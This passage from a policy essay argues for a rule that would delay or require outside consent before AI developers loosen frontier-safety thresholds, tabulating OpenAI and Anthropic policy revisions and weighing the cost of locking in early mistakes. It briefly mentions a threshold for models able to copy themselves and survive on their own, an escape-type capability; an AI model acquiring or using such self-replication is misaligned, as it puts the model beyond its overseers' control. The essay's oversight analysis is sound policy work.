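The rule needs a test of what counts as loosening, because companies rarely use the word. One workable test is whether any possible model would have reached the old threshold but not the new one, or would reach both but get weaker safeguards under the new one. If a revision is stricter in some respects and more lenient in others, the lenient part would count as loosening.

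Applied to the cases above, the rule gives these results:

| Revision | Does it loosen anything? | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, by dropping persuasion | OpenAI would have had to assess o3 for persuasion under the old framework |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes, by excluding more insiders | Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against them, delay it, or get consent |
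| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, by dropping the pause commitment | Outsiders would have had 60 days to object |
| Anthropic, April and July 2026 | Yes, on at least one reading of the old text | The old wording would have applied to models already in final tests |
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Unknown until OpenAI publishes the text | OpenAI could add monitoring at once but not raise the Critical level |

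The rule would have caused little trouble in most of these cases. It would have affected Claude Opus 4 most, because Anthropic would have had to justify the change to an outsider before benefiting from it. If Anthropic's argument about insiders was sound, it might have convinced the outsider within days.

Anthropic's Board already approves changes to the policy, but it also answers for the company's commercial success. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better outside check because its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and a regulator would be more independent still. Even a trust that always consented would be on record as approving the decision, and its members might ask questions that the chief executive would prefer to avoid.

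A developer could try to avoid the rule by reinterpreting a threshold instead of rewriting it. In April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was below the threshold for novel weapons despite the threshold's literal wording. This gave Anthropic the benefit of a looser threshold a month before it adopted one. The rule would therefore have to cover interpretations that depart from the text, because making revisions harder would otherwise just encourage developers to reinterpret thresholds.

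### The danger of locking in early mistakes

Companies write their first thresholds when they know least about the danger, so a rule against loosening thresholds also keeps them from correcting early mistakes. In 2023 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later it concluded that these abilities didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had chosen, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further testing. If it had been barred from loosening the threshold, it would have had to spend money and staff time on a danger it considered minor while more serious ones needed attention.

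A threshold that is too strict can also make people less safe. Astra's standard filters blocked nearly all the test tasks in which defenders needed a working exploit. If a threshold imposed such filters on a weaker model that was useful to defenders but barely helped criminals, keeping the threshold would benefit the criminals.

A developer that knows it can't easily loosen a threshold later will start with a lenient one, or one so vague that it never needs revising. thezvi agrees, writing that if rules can never become more lenient, they "have to never be strict". But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and thinks companies should sometimes accept the consequences of a threshold they have come to consider foolish.

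These objections are strong against a ban on loosening thresholds but much weaker against a delay. Suppose an overly strict threshold costs a developer a hypothetical $120 million a year in needless safeguards. Waiting 60 days to correct it would cost about $20 million, while a permanent ban would cost $120 million every year. If the developer instead loosens a threshold that was right, the harm may be irreversible, especially if it releases the model's weights. A short delay reduces that risk at a relatively small cost.

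Requiring an outsider's consent is riskier than requiring a delay because the outsider might never consent. A trustee who allows a looser threshold may be blamed for an attack, but few people will blame one who keeps a useless filter. It would help to set a deadline, such as 60 days, for the outsider to accept the change or reject it with published reasons. The developer could apply again when it had new evidence. If the outsider didn't answer, the old threshold would stay for another 60 days and the question would go to a second reviewer.

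Developers could also mark new thresholds as provisional, as Article 5.7 does for import restrictions, and state in advance what evidence would justify loosening them. For example, a developer might write that it will relax a biological threshold if two independent trials find that novices with the model do no better in the laboratory than novices without it. The developer could then correct an early mistake without waiting for a favourable reviewer, and would find it harder to cite a rival's next release as evidence that the threshold was wrong.
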